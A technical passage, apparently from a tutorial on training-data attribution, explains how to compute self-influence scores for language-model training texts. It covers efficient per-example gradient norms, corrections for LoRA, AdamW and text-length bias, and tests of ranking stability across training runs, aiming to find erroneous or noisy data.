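Neither set of experiments compares layers for self-influence. Thakkar and colleagues did compute self-influence, but they used only the first encoder layer and first decoder layer of mT5 to save computation. Without evidence for a particular layer, using all of them is the better default. This follows the definition, since a training step updates every layer, and for self-influence it takes less computation than one might expect. Anyone who uses fewer layers can check the ranking against an all-layer ranking on a sample of a few thousand texts.

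### One gradient per text

Training software normally returns a single gradient for a whole batch, the average over its texts. A common mistake is to use the squared length of this average as the score. If two texts have gradients (3, 0) and (−3, 0), each has a score of 9, but their average is (0, 0), whose squared length is 0. In general, the squared length of the average also includes inner products between the gradients of different texts, so the result depends on which texts share a batch.

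One of Thakkar and colleagues' methods reweights data during training. For this method, they deliberately squared the gradient of each micro-batch, a part of a batch that the hardware processes together, to get a single score. That score can be used to reweight the whole micro-batch, but it can't identify a bad text inside it.

Another mistake is failing to correct for batch size. If the loss is the mean over a batch of B texts, each text's gradient comes out B times too small and its squared length B² times too small, so *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* multiplies the squared length by B². Omitting this correction wouldn't change the ranking if all batches were the same size, but the last batch is often smaller. With batches of 32 texts and a last batch of 5, the texts in the last batch get scores about 41 times too high relative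 to the others and fill the top of the ranking.

Processing one text at a time avoids both mistakes. Goodfellow notes that this is slow because hardware works most efficiently on large matrices that cover many examples at once. It is fast enough for a few thousand texts, and it is also a good way to test faster code, since the results should match except for rounding error.

### The length without the gradient

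The faster code never forms the gradient. Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers, each of which multiplies a vector of input activations, a, by a weight matrix. The backward pass already produces the layer's error vector, δ. For a single token, the gradient for the weight in row i and column j is δᵢaⱼ.

If a = (1, 2) and δ = (3, −1), the gradient is a matrix with rows (3, 6) and (−1, −2), and its squared entries add up to 50. Goodfellow's formula ‖δ‖²‖a‖² gives the same result, 10 × 5, without computing the matrix. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the formula requires squaring 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

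For a text with several tokens, the layer's gradient is the sum of the tokens' matrices. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to trace influence to single tokens. Suppose a second token has a = (2, 0) and δ = (1, 1). Both rows of its matrix are (2, 0), so the sum has rows (5, 6) and (1, −2), with a squared length of 66. The two tokens' separate scores, 50 and 8, add up to only 58. The other 8 comes from the cross terms between the two tokens. Their errors have an inner product of 2, and so do their activations. The product of these, 4, counts twice in the double sum over tokens given earlier.

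A program can do this with two square tables. One holds the inner product of every pair of activation vectors, and the other holds the same for the errors. It then multiplies the tables entry by entry and sums the results.

*Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (Li et al., 2021) introduced this calculation for differentially private training, which caps the length of each example's gradient to protect private data. The method is called ghost clipping because it never forms the gradient. For a text of T tokens, each table has T² entries, whereas the gradient has one entry per weight. In GPT-2's embedding layer, which has about 50,000 × 768 weights, the method reduces memory use by a factor of at least 22.

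According to *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale*, the double sum moves less data through memory only when 2T² is below the number of weights in the layer. For a layer of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, the limit is about 2,900 tokens. For longer texts, it is better to form the gradient of one layer, square its entries and discard it before moving on to the next layer.

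Adding up the layers' scores gives the right total only if no two layers share parameters. Many language models use one matrix for both the input embeddings and the LM head. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) notes that ghost clipping relies on separate layers. If the two uses of a shared matrix have gradients g and g′, the squared length of its total gradient is ‖g‖² + ‖g′‖² + 2g · g′, and adding the layers' scores leaves out the last term. *Delving into Differentially Private Transformer* (2024) gives a method that computes the correct length for a shared matrix without forming the gradient.

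### What a scoring pass costs

Self-influence compares each text only with itself, so a program can discard each gradient after computing its length. Cross-influence compares each training text with every query, so a program has to store the gradients or compute them again for each new set of queries. For a model with a billion parameters, one gradient takes 4 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. The gradients of a million texts therefore take 4 petabytes, while a million self-influence scores take 4 megabytes. Much of the research on cross-influence is about reducing this storage. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), for example, keeps 64 numbers per layer for each document.

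The computing time is easy to estimate. By the usual count, a forward pass takes two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A backward pass takes four, two to carry the errors down through the layers and two to form the weight gradients. Scoring needs the forward pass and usually the errors, but it can replace the weight gradients with the double sum. For layers 4,096 wide, this gives roughly the following costs for one checkpoint:

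| Layers scored | Tokens per text | Cost compared with one training epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Last only | 512 | one third |
| First only | 512 | two thirds |
| All | 512 | three quarters |
| All | 2,048 | the same |

These estimates leave out the optimiser's computation and the part of attention that compares positions. For texts longer than 2,048 tokens, forming the gradients layer by layer keeps the amount of computation close to that of one epoch. Scoring only the first layer saves little time, because backpropagation still has to go through all the other layers to reach it.

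Scoring the data at each checkpoint takes up to as much computing as one epoch of training. For a model fine-tuned for three epochs, scoring at five checkpoints therefore takes up to 1.7 times as much computing as the fine-tuning. Pretraining often takes about one pass over the data, so scoring the whole corpus at five checkpoints could need five times as much computing as training the model. The realistic options are to score a sample or to use a smaller model.

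Another option is to record the gradient lengths during training, when the backward pass is running anyway. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* describes a program that does this for the normalisation layers without slowing training. Recording during training also removes the error from using checkpoints. In a single pass over the data, however, the model sees each text at a different stage of training, and texts from the first days get high scores because the model still predicted everything badly. Scores can be compared fairly only between texts that the model saw at about the same time.

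### Random projection

Researchers who store gradients often compress them by random projection. Pruthi and colleagues multiply the gradient by a random matrix with d rows, where d is far smaller than the number of parameters. If the matrix entries come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, the squared length of the compressed gradient equals that of the original on average. The typical error is √(2/d) of the true value, or about 4% for d = 1,024.

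They also give a faster version for linear layers, which projects δ and a separately to √d numbers each and then multiplies the results. This version is also correct on average but much noisier for self-influence. For a single token with d = 1,024, the typical error is about 36%, because both projections have only 32 rows. The errors partly average out over many tokens and layers.

Since the double sum gives the gradient's exact length, random projection only adds noise to a self-influence ranking. It is useful when a team already has projected gradients from a cross-influence study and wants a quick first list. Even then, further compression can bias the scores. *Follow the Gradient* uses 64 numbers per layer to represent a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row. The best rank-one approximation of a gradient is never longer than the gradient, and it loses the most length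 for texts whose tokens' gradients point in many different directions.

### Scoring a model fine-tuned with LoRA

LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product BA of two thin matrices. A has r rows and B has r columns, where r, the rank, is often between 8 and 64. For an input x, the layer's output is Wx + BAx. At the usual initialisation, A is random and B is zero, so the model starts out unchanged.

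The gradient for B is δ(Ax)ᵀ, and the gradient for A is (Bᵀδ)xᵀ. While B is zero, the gradient for A is therefore zero for every text, and the whole score comes from B:

‖δ‖² ‖Ax‖²

This is the full layer's score, ‖δ‖²‖x‖², with the input x replaced by its random projection Ax. The token used above, with x = (1, 2) and δ = (3, −1), has a full score of 50. At rank 1, A = (0.6, 0.8) gives 48.4, but A = (0.8, −0.4) gives 0 because Ax = 0. The error tends to shrink as the rank increases. If the entries of A are drawn from a normal distribution, the typical error for a single token is about 50% at rank 8 and 18% at rank 64.

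Scores computed at the start of fine-tuning are still more useful than those computed at the start of ordinary training, because the model already predicts text well and its errors δ carry information. A later checkpoint is better, since both matrices then contribute. How much each contributes is partly arbitrary, because A and B can be rescaled against each other like the neighbouring layers described earlier. In Vitel and Chhabra's cross-influence experiments, scores from the B matrices attached to the attention layers' value weights identified the largest share of the planted noise. Whether the same holds for self-influence needs to be tested.

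The LoRA score is the right quantity for a model fine-tuned with LoRA, because it predicts how much a step that updates only A and B would lower the loss. If training changed all the model's weights, adding LoRA matrices just for scoring gives a noisy approximation of the full score.

### Models trained with AdamW

The TracIn formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. AdamW keeps a running average m of each parameter's recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and moves the parameter by about −ηm/√v, where η is the learning rate. A gradient of a given size therefore moves a parameter further if that parameter's gradients are usually small.

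A simple correction is to treat v as fixed and divide each squared entry by √v:

Σᵢ gᵢ² / √vᵢ

Suppose two texts have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 1), and √v is 4 for the first parameter and 0.1 for the second. The plain scores are 4 and 1. The corrected scores are 4/4 = 1 and 1/0.1 = 10, so the order reverses. The correction requires more computation. Every weight now has its own divisor, so the double sum over tokens no longer works and the program has to form each text's gradient layer by layer. The correction also requires the saved values of v, which a published checkpoint may not include.

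This correction ignores an example's effect on m and v, which carry its influence into later steps. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived a formula that follows this effect to the end of training. They compared it with an existing formula that also follows later steps but assumes plain gradient descent. To find the true effect of an example, they left it out of one training step, repeated the rest of the run with the same batches, and measured the change in loss on separate test items.

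Llama 3.2-1B was fine-tuned on 512 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers, and the run was repeated for 50 randomly chosen examples. The test items were dialogues to summarise. A similar test used GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. The table gives the rank correlation between each formula's estimates and the true effects.

| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
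|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.197 | 0.342 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |
| GPT-2 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |

The gain comes from matching the formula to the optimiser. When Deng and colleagues trained a small digit classifier with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001, the plain formula reached 0.707 and the AdamW formula only 0.047. At the highest learning rate for Llama, however, even the corrected estimates agreed only weakly with the true effects, because the straight-line approximation gets worse as the steps get larger.

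All these numbers are for cross-influence. The mismatch may matter less for self-influence, where reweighting the parameters can't turn a positive contribution into a negative one. But it can still reorder texts, as the example with two gradients shows. If the values of v are available, scoring a few thousand texts with and without the simple correction shows how much the choice matters for a given model. If the two lists have mostly the same texts at the top, the plain formula is good enough for choosing what to inspect, and so is its double sum, which takes less compute.

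## Correcting for text length and other causes of large gradients

In a dataset of questions and answers, the shortest answers often get the highest self-influence scores, even when nothing is wrong with them. A reviewer who starts with the highest scores may read hundreds of one-word answers before reaching the first garbled paragraph. Much of this length bias comes from how token gradients add up.

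### A shared part plus noise

Suppose each token's gradient is the sum of a vector m and a noise vector. The vector m is the same for every token in the text and might reflect the text's topic or language. The noise is independent across tokens, with mean zero and mean squared length s².

Fine-tuning software often averages the loss over a text's tokens. The text's gradient is then m plus the average of T noise vectors, where T is the number of tokens. Independent noise vectors point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, so their average has an expected squared length of only s²/T. The expected score at one checkpoint, leaving out the learning rate, is

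‖m‖² + s²/T

With ‖m‖² = 1 and s² = 100, this gives 21 for a text of 5 tokens and 1.2 for a text of 500, even though single-token gradients have the same expected squared length, 101, in both texts. If half of the long text were garbled and its s² rose to 400, it would score 1.8, still far below the ordinary short text. It would need an s² of 10,000 to reach 21.

If the software sums the loss over tokens instead of averaging it, the gradient is T times longer and the score T² times higher, so the bias reverses. Some software gives every token in a batch equal weight, which amounts to summing. If the engineer still measures each text's loss per token, the predicted drop in that loss is the inner product of the summed gradient and the averaged one.

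| Loss | Expected score | 5 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | ‖m‖² + s²/T | 21 | 1.2 |
| Summed | T²‖m‖² + Ts² | 525 | 300,000 |
| Summed in training, averaged in measurement | T‖m‖² + s² | 105 | 600 |

All three scores can correctly estimate what a training step does. With an averaged loss, a step on a very short text does lower that text's loss more. The length effect is therefore not an error in the influence formula, and Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) make the same point about cross-influence in *LESS*, a method for choosing fine-tuning data. The effect becomes a problem when someone uses the score to look for bad texts. Pretraining often avoids it because the software cuts the corpus into pieces of equal length.

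### Where the simple model goes wrong

Xia and colleagues suggest this model as an explanation for their measurements, but they doubt that the noise is independent, since the tokens in a text are related in meaning. Suppose instead that each run of ten neighbouring tokens shares one noise vector. A 5-token text then contains one noise vector and scores 101, while a 500-token text contains 50 and scores 3. The short text scores about 34 times as much as the long one, compared with 17.5 times with independent noise, and length makes no difference below ten tokens. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the bias more reliably than its size.

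There is some evidence that the dependence is weak. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) uses the same formula for batches of examples. Its experiments with LSTMs, an older type of language model, varied the number of sequences in a batch and their length. The ratio of gradient noise to the average gradient depended mainly on the total number of tokens. If tokens in the same sequence shared much of their noise, many short sequences should have given a less noisy gradient than a few long ones with the same total number of tokens.

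The noise also depends on a token's position. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) compared responses of different lengths in Dolly, a set of instructions with human-written answers. The 1,000 shortest responses, with 4 to 9 tokens each, had average losses between 2 and 12. For responses of 40 to 49 tokens and for the 1,000 longest, the losses were mostly between 1 and 4. In the short responses, the high loss came from the first token and the end-of-text marker. The first token is hard to predict because a response can begin in many ways. A model that has mostly seen longer responses gives the end marker a low probability so early in the text.

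Suppose these two tokens each have a loss of 6 and all others have a loss of 1.5. The average loss is then 3 for a 6-token response that contains both, and 1.52 for a 200-token response in which only the first token is surprising. Ranking by average loss therefore also favours short responses, even though it involves no noise vectors that could cancel.

Leaving the first token and the end marker out of the loss removes this effect. But a text accidentally cut off mid-sentence also has a surprising end marker, and a reviewer would want to find that text.

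### Length bias in real datasets

Xia and colleagues found that gradient norms shrink as responses get longer in all the instruction datasets they examined. Adam's updates shrink in the same way, because Adam's divisors are almost the same for every text and so can't remove differences in gradient size between texts.

They then used cross-influence to choose 5% of about 270,000 examples for each of three benchmarks and fine-tuned a model on the chosen data. The lengths are in tokens.

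| Benchmark | Random: length, score | Raw gradients: length, score | Gradients scaled to length one: length, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 105, 46.5 | 11, 47.3 | 15, 50.2 |
| TydiQA | 105, 52.7 | 20, 52.3 | 44, 56.2 |
| BBH | 105, 38.9 | 19, 37.4 | 101, 41.5 |

With raw gradients, the chosen responses were five to ten times shorter than random ones, and on two benchmarks, training on them worked no better than training on random ones. Even with scaling, the responses chosen for MMLU stayed short, perhaps because MMLU is a multiple-choice test with single-letter answers. *LearnAlign* (2025) also found that shorter responses tend to have larger gradients in reinforcement learning data.

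These experiments used cross-influence, which includes the training example's gradient once. Self-influence includes it twice, so the bias should be stronger. In the simple model, the short text's gradient norm is about 4.2 times the long text's, and its self-influence is 17.5 times as high.

Text length can also correlate with the type of task. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) measured how strongly training data influenced seven target tasks, using gradients scaled to unit norm. Among six of the seven tasks, those with longer answers received less influence, with a correlation of −0.769. Among examples of the same task, there was no clear negative trend. A strong length effect in a dataset that mixes multiple-choice questions with essays can therefore be partly due to differences between the tasks.

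The bias can appear even when the loss doesn't average over tokens. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) examines 155,577 comparisons in which people chose the better of two responses. People preferred the shorter response in 40.3% of all pairs, but in 80.6% of the top 10% by TracIn and 57.2% of the top 10% by influence functions. The loss has one term per pair, so the result can't be explained by token noise cancelling out in an average. The model may learn to favour longer responses and then predict the exceptions badly, but Driss and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

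### Measuring the bias on one's own data

The same kind of audit works for self-influence and takes minutes. It compares the median text length in the top 10% of the ranking with the median in a random 10% of the data. If the two differ greatly, the score favours either short or long texts. The audit does not show whether length itself is the cause, since short texts might also contain more mistakes.

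A second test isolates the effect of averaging. It takes a few hundred texts of at least 500 tokens and computes each text's score twice, averaging the loss over 5 randomly chosen tokens the first time and 500 the second. The model reads the full text both times. Since the texts, their tasks and their errors stay the same, only the number of tokens can explain a systematic difference between the scores.

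The two results also allow an estimate of m and s², by a method that *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* uses for batch sizes. If the average scores are A with 5 tokens and B with 500, then

‖m‖² ≈ (500B − 5A)/495 and s² ≈ (A − B)/(1/5 − 1/500)

With A = 21 and B = 1.2, these give ‖m‖² = 1 and s² = 100, as in the example above. The two parts contribute equally at a length of s²/‖m‖² tokens, here 100. With an averaged loss, length has little effect on the scores of texts much longer than this. If neighbouring tokens share noise, repeating the test with 5 neighbouring tokens will give a higher score than with 5 scattered ones.

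### Why scaling to length one cannot help

Xia and colleagues improved cross-influence by scaling each gradient to length one, which worked because the gradient's direction still carries information. The same scaling gives every text a self-influence score of exactly 1, because self-influence depends only on the gradient's length.

A milder form of scaling doesn't solve the problem either. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, wanted training examples that explain a particular prediction. Ordinary influence functions kept returning the same outliers for many different test items, so they divided each example's influence by a measure of its effect on the whole model. One version divides by the square root of the example's self-influence. Applied to the example itself, this gives

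self-influence / √self-influence = √self-influence

The numbers change, but the order stays exactly the same.

Their other version divides by ‖H⁻¹g‖, the size of the change in the parameters. The self-influence score becomes gᵀH⁻¹g/‖H⁻¹g‖, which is the length of g times the cosine of the angle between g and H⁻¹g. This division can change the ranking, but doubling a gradient still doubles the score, so short texts keep an advantage. Without the Hessian, the cosine is 1 and the ranking is again the same as the original.

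Barshan and colleagues' results also show why someone looking for errors should not want this normalisation. For 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, they listed the five most helpful training images for each. Influence functions returned only 4,869 different images, to whose labels the model gave an average probability of 0.511. The relative version returned 26,430 images with an average probability of 0.928. It works by moving badly predicted examples down the list, and these are the examples a reviewer hopes to see. (Some harmful examples have low loss, and for those renormalisation can help.)

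### Comparing texts of similar length

The simplest usable correction is to sort the texts into length bands and inspect the top few percent of each by score. This requires no assumption about how the score depends on length, but it relies on errors being about equally common in every band. If nearly all the errors are in short texts, the reviewer will spend most of their time on clean long ones. Reading perhaps 50 texts from the top of each band first shows which bands are worth reading further.

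With an averaged loss, the bands need to be narrow for short texts. In the example above, the expected score falls from 26 to 12.1 between 4 and 9 tokens, so a band covering this range would still mostly rank texts by length. Between 256 and 512 tokens, the score falls only from 1.39 to 1.20. If the data come from several tasks or sources, each needs its own bands.

Small datasets may not have enough texts to fill the bands. The reviewer can instead fit a regression that predicts the logarithm of the score from the logarithm of the length, then rank texts by the residual, which measures how far a text's score lies above what is normal for its length. Suppose a 5-token text scores 30 where 21 is normal, and a 500-token text scores 1.8 where 1.2 is normal. Their scores are 1.43 and 1.5 times the normal value, so the long text now ranks higher.

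A flexible curve is safer than a straight line for this regression. A straight line assumes that doubling the length always changes the score by the same factor, but in the simple model the slope on the logarithmic scale is −0.95 at 5 tokens and −0.17 at 500. The residuals also tend to vary more for short texts, whose scores depend on only a few tokens, so short texts can fill both the top and the bottom of the list. Dividing each residual by the typical spread at that length prevents this.

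Bands and regression both remove every score difference that goes along with length, including differences caused by real defects. If a scraper often saved only the first few words of a page, the damaged texts would score high partly because they were short. After the correction, the reviewer would compare them mainly with each other. Reading a random sample of the shortest texts before correcting anything can reveal this kind of damage.

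*MADS* (2026), a method for choosing instruction data, includes a control that works for both corrections. It compares the selected instructions with a random set that has the same distribution of lengths. A reviewer can compare the flagged texts with a random set matched in the same way and count the errors in each. If the flagged texts contain no more errors than the random ones, the score adds nothing beyond length for finding errors.

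### Scoring tokens separately

Another approach is to compute the squared gradient length of each token's loss and average it over the text. In the simple model, the result is ‖m‖² + s² = 101 at every length, because squaring before averaging prevents the gradients from canceling. This approach requires no fitted curve, but it assumes that tokens are equally hard to predict in short and long texts. The first token and the end marker violate this assumption.

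The average can also hide a local mistake. If one token in a 500-token text has a squared length of 10,000 instead of 101, the average rises only from 101 to about 121. Using the highest token score would reveal the mistake but bring back a length bias, this time giving long texts higher scores. If 1% of normal tokens exceed some level, a clean 5-token text has a 5% chance of containing at least one, and a clean 500-token text has a 99% chance. Highest scores therefore also need to be compared within length bands. They also show the reviewer which word to check.

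Scoring each token separately leaves out the inner products between different tokens' gradients. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) argues that these products carry information about the whole sequence, and that token-by-token and whole-text scores agree only when the products are negligible. Because token-by-token scores omit these products, they give a repeated misspelling less emphasis than the whole-text score does.

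Token scores can also take far more computation. Each token's full gradient needs its own backward pass, so a 500-token text needs 500 of them. But exact token scores for the last layer need only one forward pass, because each is the prediction error times the squared length of the features.

*TRIM* (2025) supports the general idea of scoring tokens, although it uses attention instead of gradients. For a set of school mathematics problems, it selected longer examples on average than two methods that score whole examples. The examples selected by LESS averaged 323 tokens, and those selected by the other method averaged 259. LESS scales gradients to a norm of one, so this scaling had not removed the preference for short texts.

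### Timesteps in diffusion models

An example can also have a large gradient for reasons unrelated to whether it is wrong, such as large features. In diffusion models, which generate images, a gradient can be large by chance. Training adds random noise to an image and teaches the model to predict that noise. The timestep sets how much noise to add, and the software picks it at random each time it uses an image.

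Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, found that the gradient's length depends heavily on the choice of timestep. They trained a model on 10,000 artworks. Among 50 of these, an artwork tended to rank higher by gradient length the closer its timestep was to the one that gave it the longest gradient, with a correlation of 0.7. They also took 500 artworks with almost no influence on a test image and switched each to its longest-gradient timestep, which raised them an average of 4,287 places in the ranking by size of influence.

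Yet a standard test of self-influence did not reveal the problem. Xie and colleagues trained another model on 5,000 photographs of aeroplanes and 200 handwritten zeros. When the images were ranked by uncorrected self-influence score, 176 of the zeros were in the top 200 and all of them were in the top 300.

Suppose, for example, that ordinary images have a squared gradient length of 1, the zeros have 100, and the timestep multiplies each by a random factor between 1 and 10. Ordinary images then score between 1 and 10, and zeros between 100 and 1,000. The test finds every zero, even though chance alone determines the order of the ordinary images. A subtly corrupted aeroplane with a squared length of 3 would score between 3 and 30, so many ordinary images could outrank it.

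Xie and colleagues' correction scales gradients to length one, and it still placed 169 zeros in the top 200. The scores don't all become 1, because each comes from comparing two different gradients, one from the timestep used in training and the other averaged over many timesteps. The corrected score therefore measures how well an image's gradients agree in direction across timesteps. A similar score for text could compare the gradients from two halves of the same text, but it would need testing before use.

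For ordinary self-influence, a simpler remedy is to score every image at the same timesteps, so that random differences in timesteps don't affect the comparison. Text length can't be corrected this way, because it is a fixed property of the text and may be related to its quality.

A similar test to the one with the zeros, but for text, is to plant strings of random characters in the data and check whether they all reach the top of the ranking. A better test is to plant realistic errors, such as a wrong date or two answers of similar length swapped between questions. These errors should go into texts of every length, so that the team can calculate the share found in each length band. If the top of the ranking contains 90% of the errors planted in the shortest texts and 10% of those in the longest, the score still has a length bias, even if the overall share is high.

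## Checking that the ranking is stable

A random seed sets a model's initial parameters and the order of its training examples. If a text ranks 50th after one training run and 80,000th after another that differs only in its seed, the change in rank comes from the seed rather than the text. A score can therefore reflect the data only to the extent that it stays consistent across seeds.

Researchers measure stability by training twice on the same data, scoring the examples with both models and comparing the two rankings. Rank correlation compares the complete orderings. Top-tenth overlap is the share of the highest-scoring 10% in one ranking that is also in the top 10% of the other. If the rankings were unrelated, each example in one top tenth would have a one-in-ten chance of being in the other, so the expected overlap would be 10%.

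Two rankings can be highly correlated and still put different texts at the top. Suppose two rankings of 1,000 texts are identical except that the first hundred texts and the second hundred trade places. Their correlation is 0.988, but their top 100s don't overlap, so a reviewer with time for 100 texts would read a completely different set from each. Someone who plans to read only the top 1% should measure the overlap within that 1%, where two unrelated rankings would share 1% of their texts on average.

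### Two runs on the same data

Bejan and colleagues trained two language models twice each, changing the seed, data order and batch size together between runs to test the worst case for stability. They fine-tuned LongT5-base, a 220-million-parameter model that handles long inputs, on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with passages from Wikipedia. They also trained a 60-million-parameter Transformer from scratch on the Paracrawl translation data.

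They computed self-influence with TracIn and with ABIF, an influence function that keeps only the directions in which the loss curves most. In the table, "first" and "last" mean the first two or last two layers of the encoder, the decoder or both. Each cell gives the overlap between the top tenths of two rankings, followed by their rank correlation.

| Score and layers | LongT5, Natural Questions | Transformer, Paracrawl |
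|---|---|---|
| TracIn, first | 80.49%, 0.938 | 63.47%, 0.872 |
| TracIn, last | 86.95%, 0.949 | 64.83%, 0.901 |
| ABIF, first | 77.78%, 0.781 | 40.71%, 0.727 |
| ABIF, last | 87.67%, 0.933 | 51.03%, 0.726 |
| ABIF, all | 78.03%, 0.804 | 44.58%, 0.771 |

Every overlap is far above 10%. TracIn with all layers was too slow to run, so its stability remains untested.

Bejan and colleagues attribute the lower overlaps on Paracrawl to its poor quality. They estimate that more than 90% of it is noise, so the cutoff for the top tenth falls among bad pairs, and it hardly matters which of them are included. Another possible reason is that both LongT5 runs started from the same pretrained model, while the Transformer runs had no common start. The TracIn overlap may also be lower because the Paracrawl scores came from a single checkpoint and from gradients compressed to 30 numbers, which gives a typical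 error of about 26% in the squared length. Compression can't explain everything, though, because the ABIF overlaps fell even further.

The scoring step added little noise. When Bejan and colleagues recomputed ABIF on the same LongT5 model with different settings, the correlation was 0.99, so nearly all the disagreement on Natural Questions came from training. But each figure in the table comes from one pair of runs, and another pair could give somewhat different numbers.

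### The older results on cross-influence

Influence scores have a reputation for instability largely because of *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (Karthikeyan and Søgaard, 2021). Karthikeyan and Søgaard trained small image classifiers on about 1,000 handwritten digits or 800 letters, with two classes in each dataset, and changed the seed, the data order or the batch size. For each of 200 test items, they ranked the training examples by cross-influence and compared the rankings between runs.

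| Method | Rank correlation | Overlap of top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.004 to 0.116 | 10% to 27% |
| Influence functions | 0.004 to 0.066 | 26% to 33% |
| TracIn | 0.830 to 0.954 | 56% to 79% |

Bejan and colleagues contrast their correlations with correlations below 0.07 for influence functions. Measured by correlation, TracIn's cross-influence scores were already about as stable as its self-influence scores later proved to be on language data. Much of the difference therefore comes from using TracIn instead of influence functions, and less comes from the switch to self-influence than it appears from the two headline numbers.

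Some of TracIn's correlation may come simply from agreement about class. If two runs agreed only on which of two equally large classes helps a test item, and ordered the examples within each class at random, their correlation would still be 0.75. But their overlap would be only 20%. TracIn's overlap was higher, so its rankings agreed on more than class.

The influence functions show the opposite pattern, with an overlap of about 30% and almost no correlation. Sign changes between runs could produce this. If every example kept the size of its influence but got a random sign in each run, the correlation would be zero and the overlap 50%. Self-influence keeps the same sign as long as the loss curves upwards. Karthikeyan and Søgaard also inverted the full Hessian and found that small changes in damping altered the scores a lot. ABIF may also do better because it leaves out the flattest directions,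 where dividing by a tiny curvature magnifies small differences between runs.

Scores from gradients recorded during training can be less stable than scores computed from saved checkpoints. When a version of TracIn credited each example with the actual drop in loss at its own step, its scores had a correlation of only 0.43 to 0.50 between data orders. The checkpoint version reached 0.95 because it evaluates all examples at the same parameters.

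*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested a different property, whether influence functions predict the effect of retraining without an example. On handwritten digits, for the test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.87 for a network of 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs, it was below 0.15.

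Either the estimate or the retraining can cause such a result. On ImageNet, two more passes through the complete data changed the loss on one test image by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of deleting a single photograph. The near-zero correlations for leave-one-out retraining in the table also suggest that retraining is noisy. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) considered the cause of the fragility unclear and re-examined the procedures that researchers use to validate these estimates. Retraining is probably a more reliable check for self-influence, because deleting the only photograph that labels a particular cat "chair" changes the prediction on that photograph far more than a new seed usually would.

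### A larger model or a different architecture

Self-influence is much less stable when the model changes. Bejan and colleagues compared LongT5-base with LongT5-large, which has 770 million parameters. They also compared two versions of LongT5-base, one in which each token attends only to its neighbours and one in which it also attends to summaries of the whole text. The figures below are for ABIF on Natural Questions.

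| What differs | First layers | All layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, data order and batch size | 78%, 0.781 | 78%, 0.804 | 88%, 0.933 |
| Model size | 68%, 0.630 | 68%, 0.621 | 42%, 0.432 |
| Type of attention | 61%, 0.591 | 60%, 0.591 | 42%, 0.292 |

The last layers give the most stable ranking when only the training run changes and the least stable one when the model changes. A team that scores data with one model and trains another should therefore not rely on the last layers alone. Even with all layers, about a third of the examples in the top tenth changed between the two model sizes, so using a smaller model to save computation affects which examples rank highest.

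Models that disagree more in their answers also disagree more in their scores. The share of test questions that only one of the two models answered correctly was 8.6% for the two training runs, 12.8% for the two sizes and 13.5% for the two types of attention. Three comparisons are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense for a score that depends on prediction error.

In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) found the same dependence in image classifiers. They computed a range of difficulty scores, including the gradient norm, for two families of networks trained on CIFAR-10. For most of the scores, the values for eight well-chosen images were enough to identify a network's family. So a ranking that stays stable across seeds can still depend on the architecture as well as the data.

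### Stable and still wrong

High stability across seeds shows only that something other than chance determines the order. For example, ranking texts by length gives a correlation of exactly 1 between seeds but finds errors only by luck.

GraNd, the score by Paul and colleagues that averages an example's gradient length over several networks, is a real example. As described earlier, before training it mostly follows the size of the input image. Averaging strengthens this dependence because it cancels the part of the score that comes from each network's random starting values, leaving a very repeatable measure of image size.

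Kirsch could not reproduce the claim that this untrained score helps with pruning, the removal of less useful images. In one of the two reproductions, it worked worse than removing images at random. Gradient lengths from the 20th of 200 passes through the data did help with pruning, about as well as the prediction error alone. The two versions of GraNd had little correlation, and comparing scores between seeds could not have shown which version was useful.

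Length bias can likewise make the ranking of a text dataset look more stable than it is. If both runs rank the shorter half of the texts above the longer half, but the order within each half is unrelated between runs, the correlation is again 0.75. Stability within groups of similar length is therefore more informative than stability over the whole dataset. But a stable ranking may still fail to find wrong labels. The last-layer ABIF ranking of LongT5 was stable between runs, yet its top fifth contained none of the wrong labels identified by human annotators.

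### Influence as a hypothesis test

Some recent work includes the randomness of training in the definition of influence. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) try to predict how the whole distribution of a model's outputs over many training runs depends on the data. An example can change that distribution drastically while barely changing its average.

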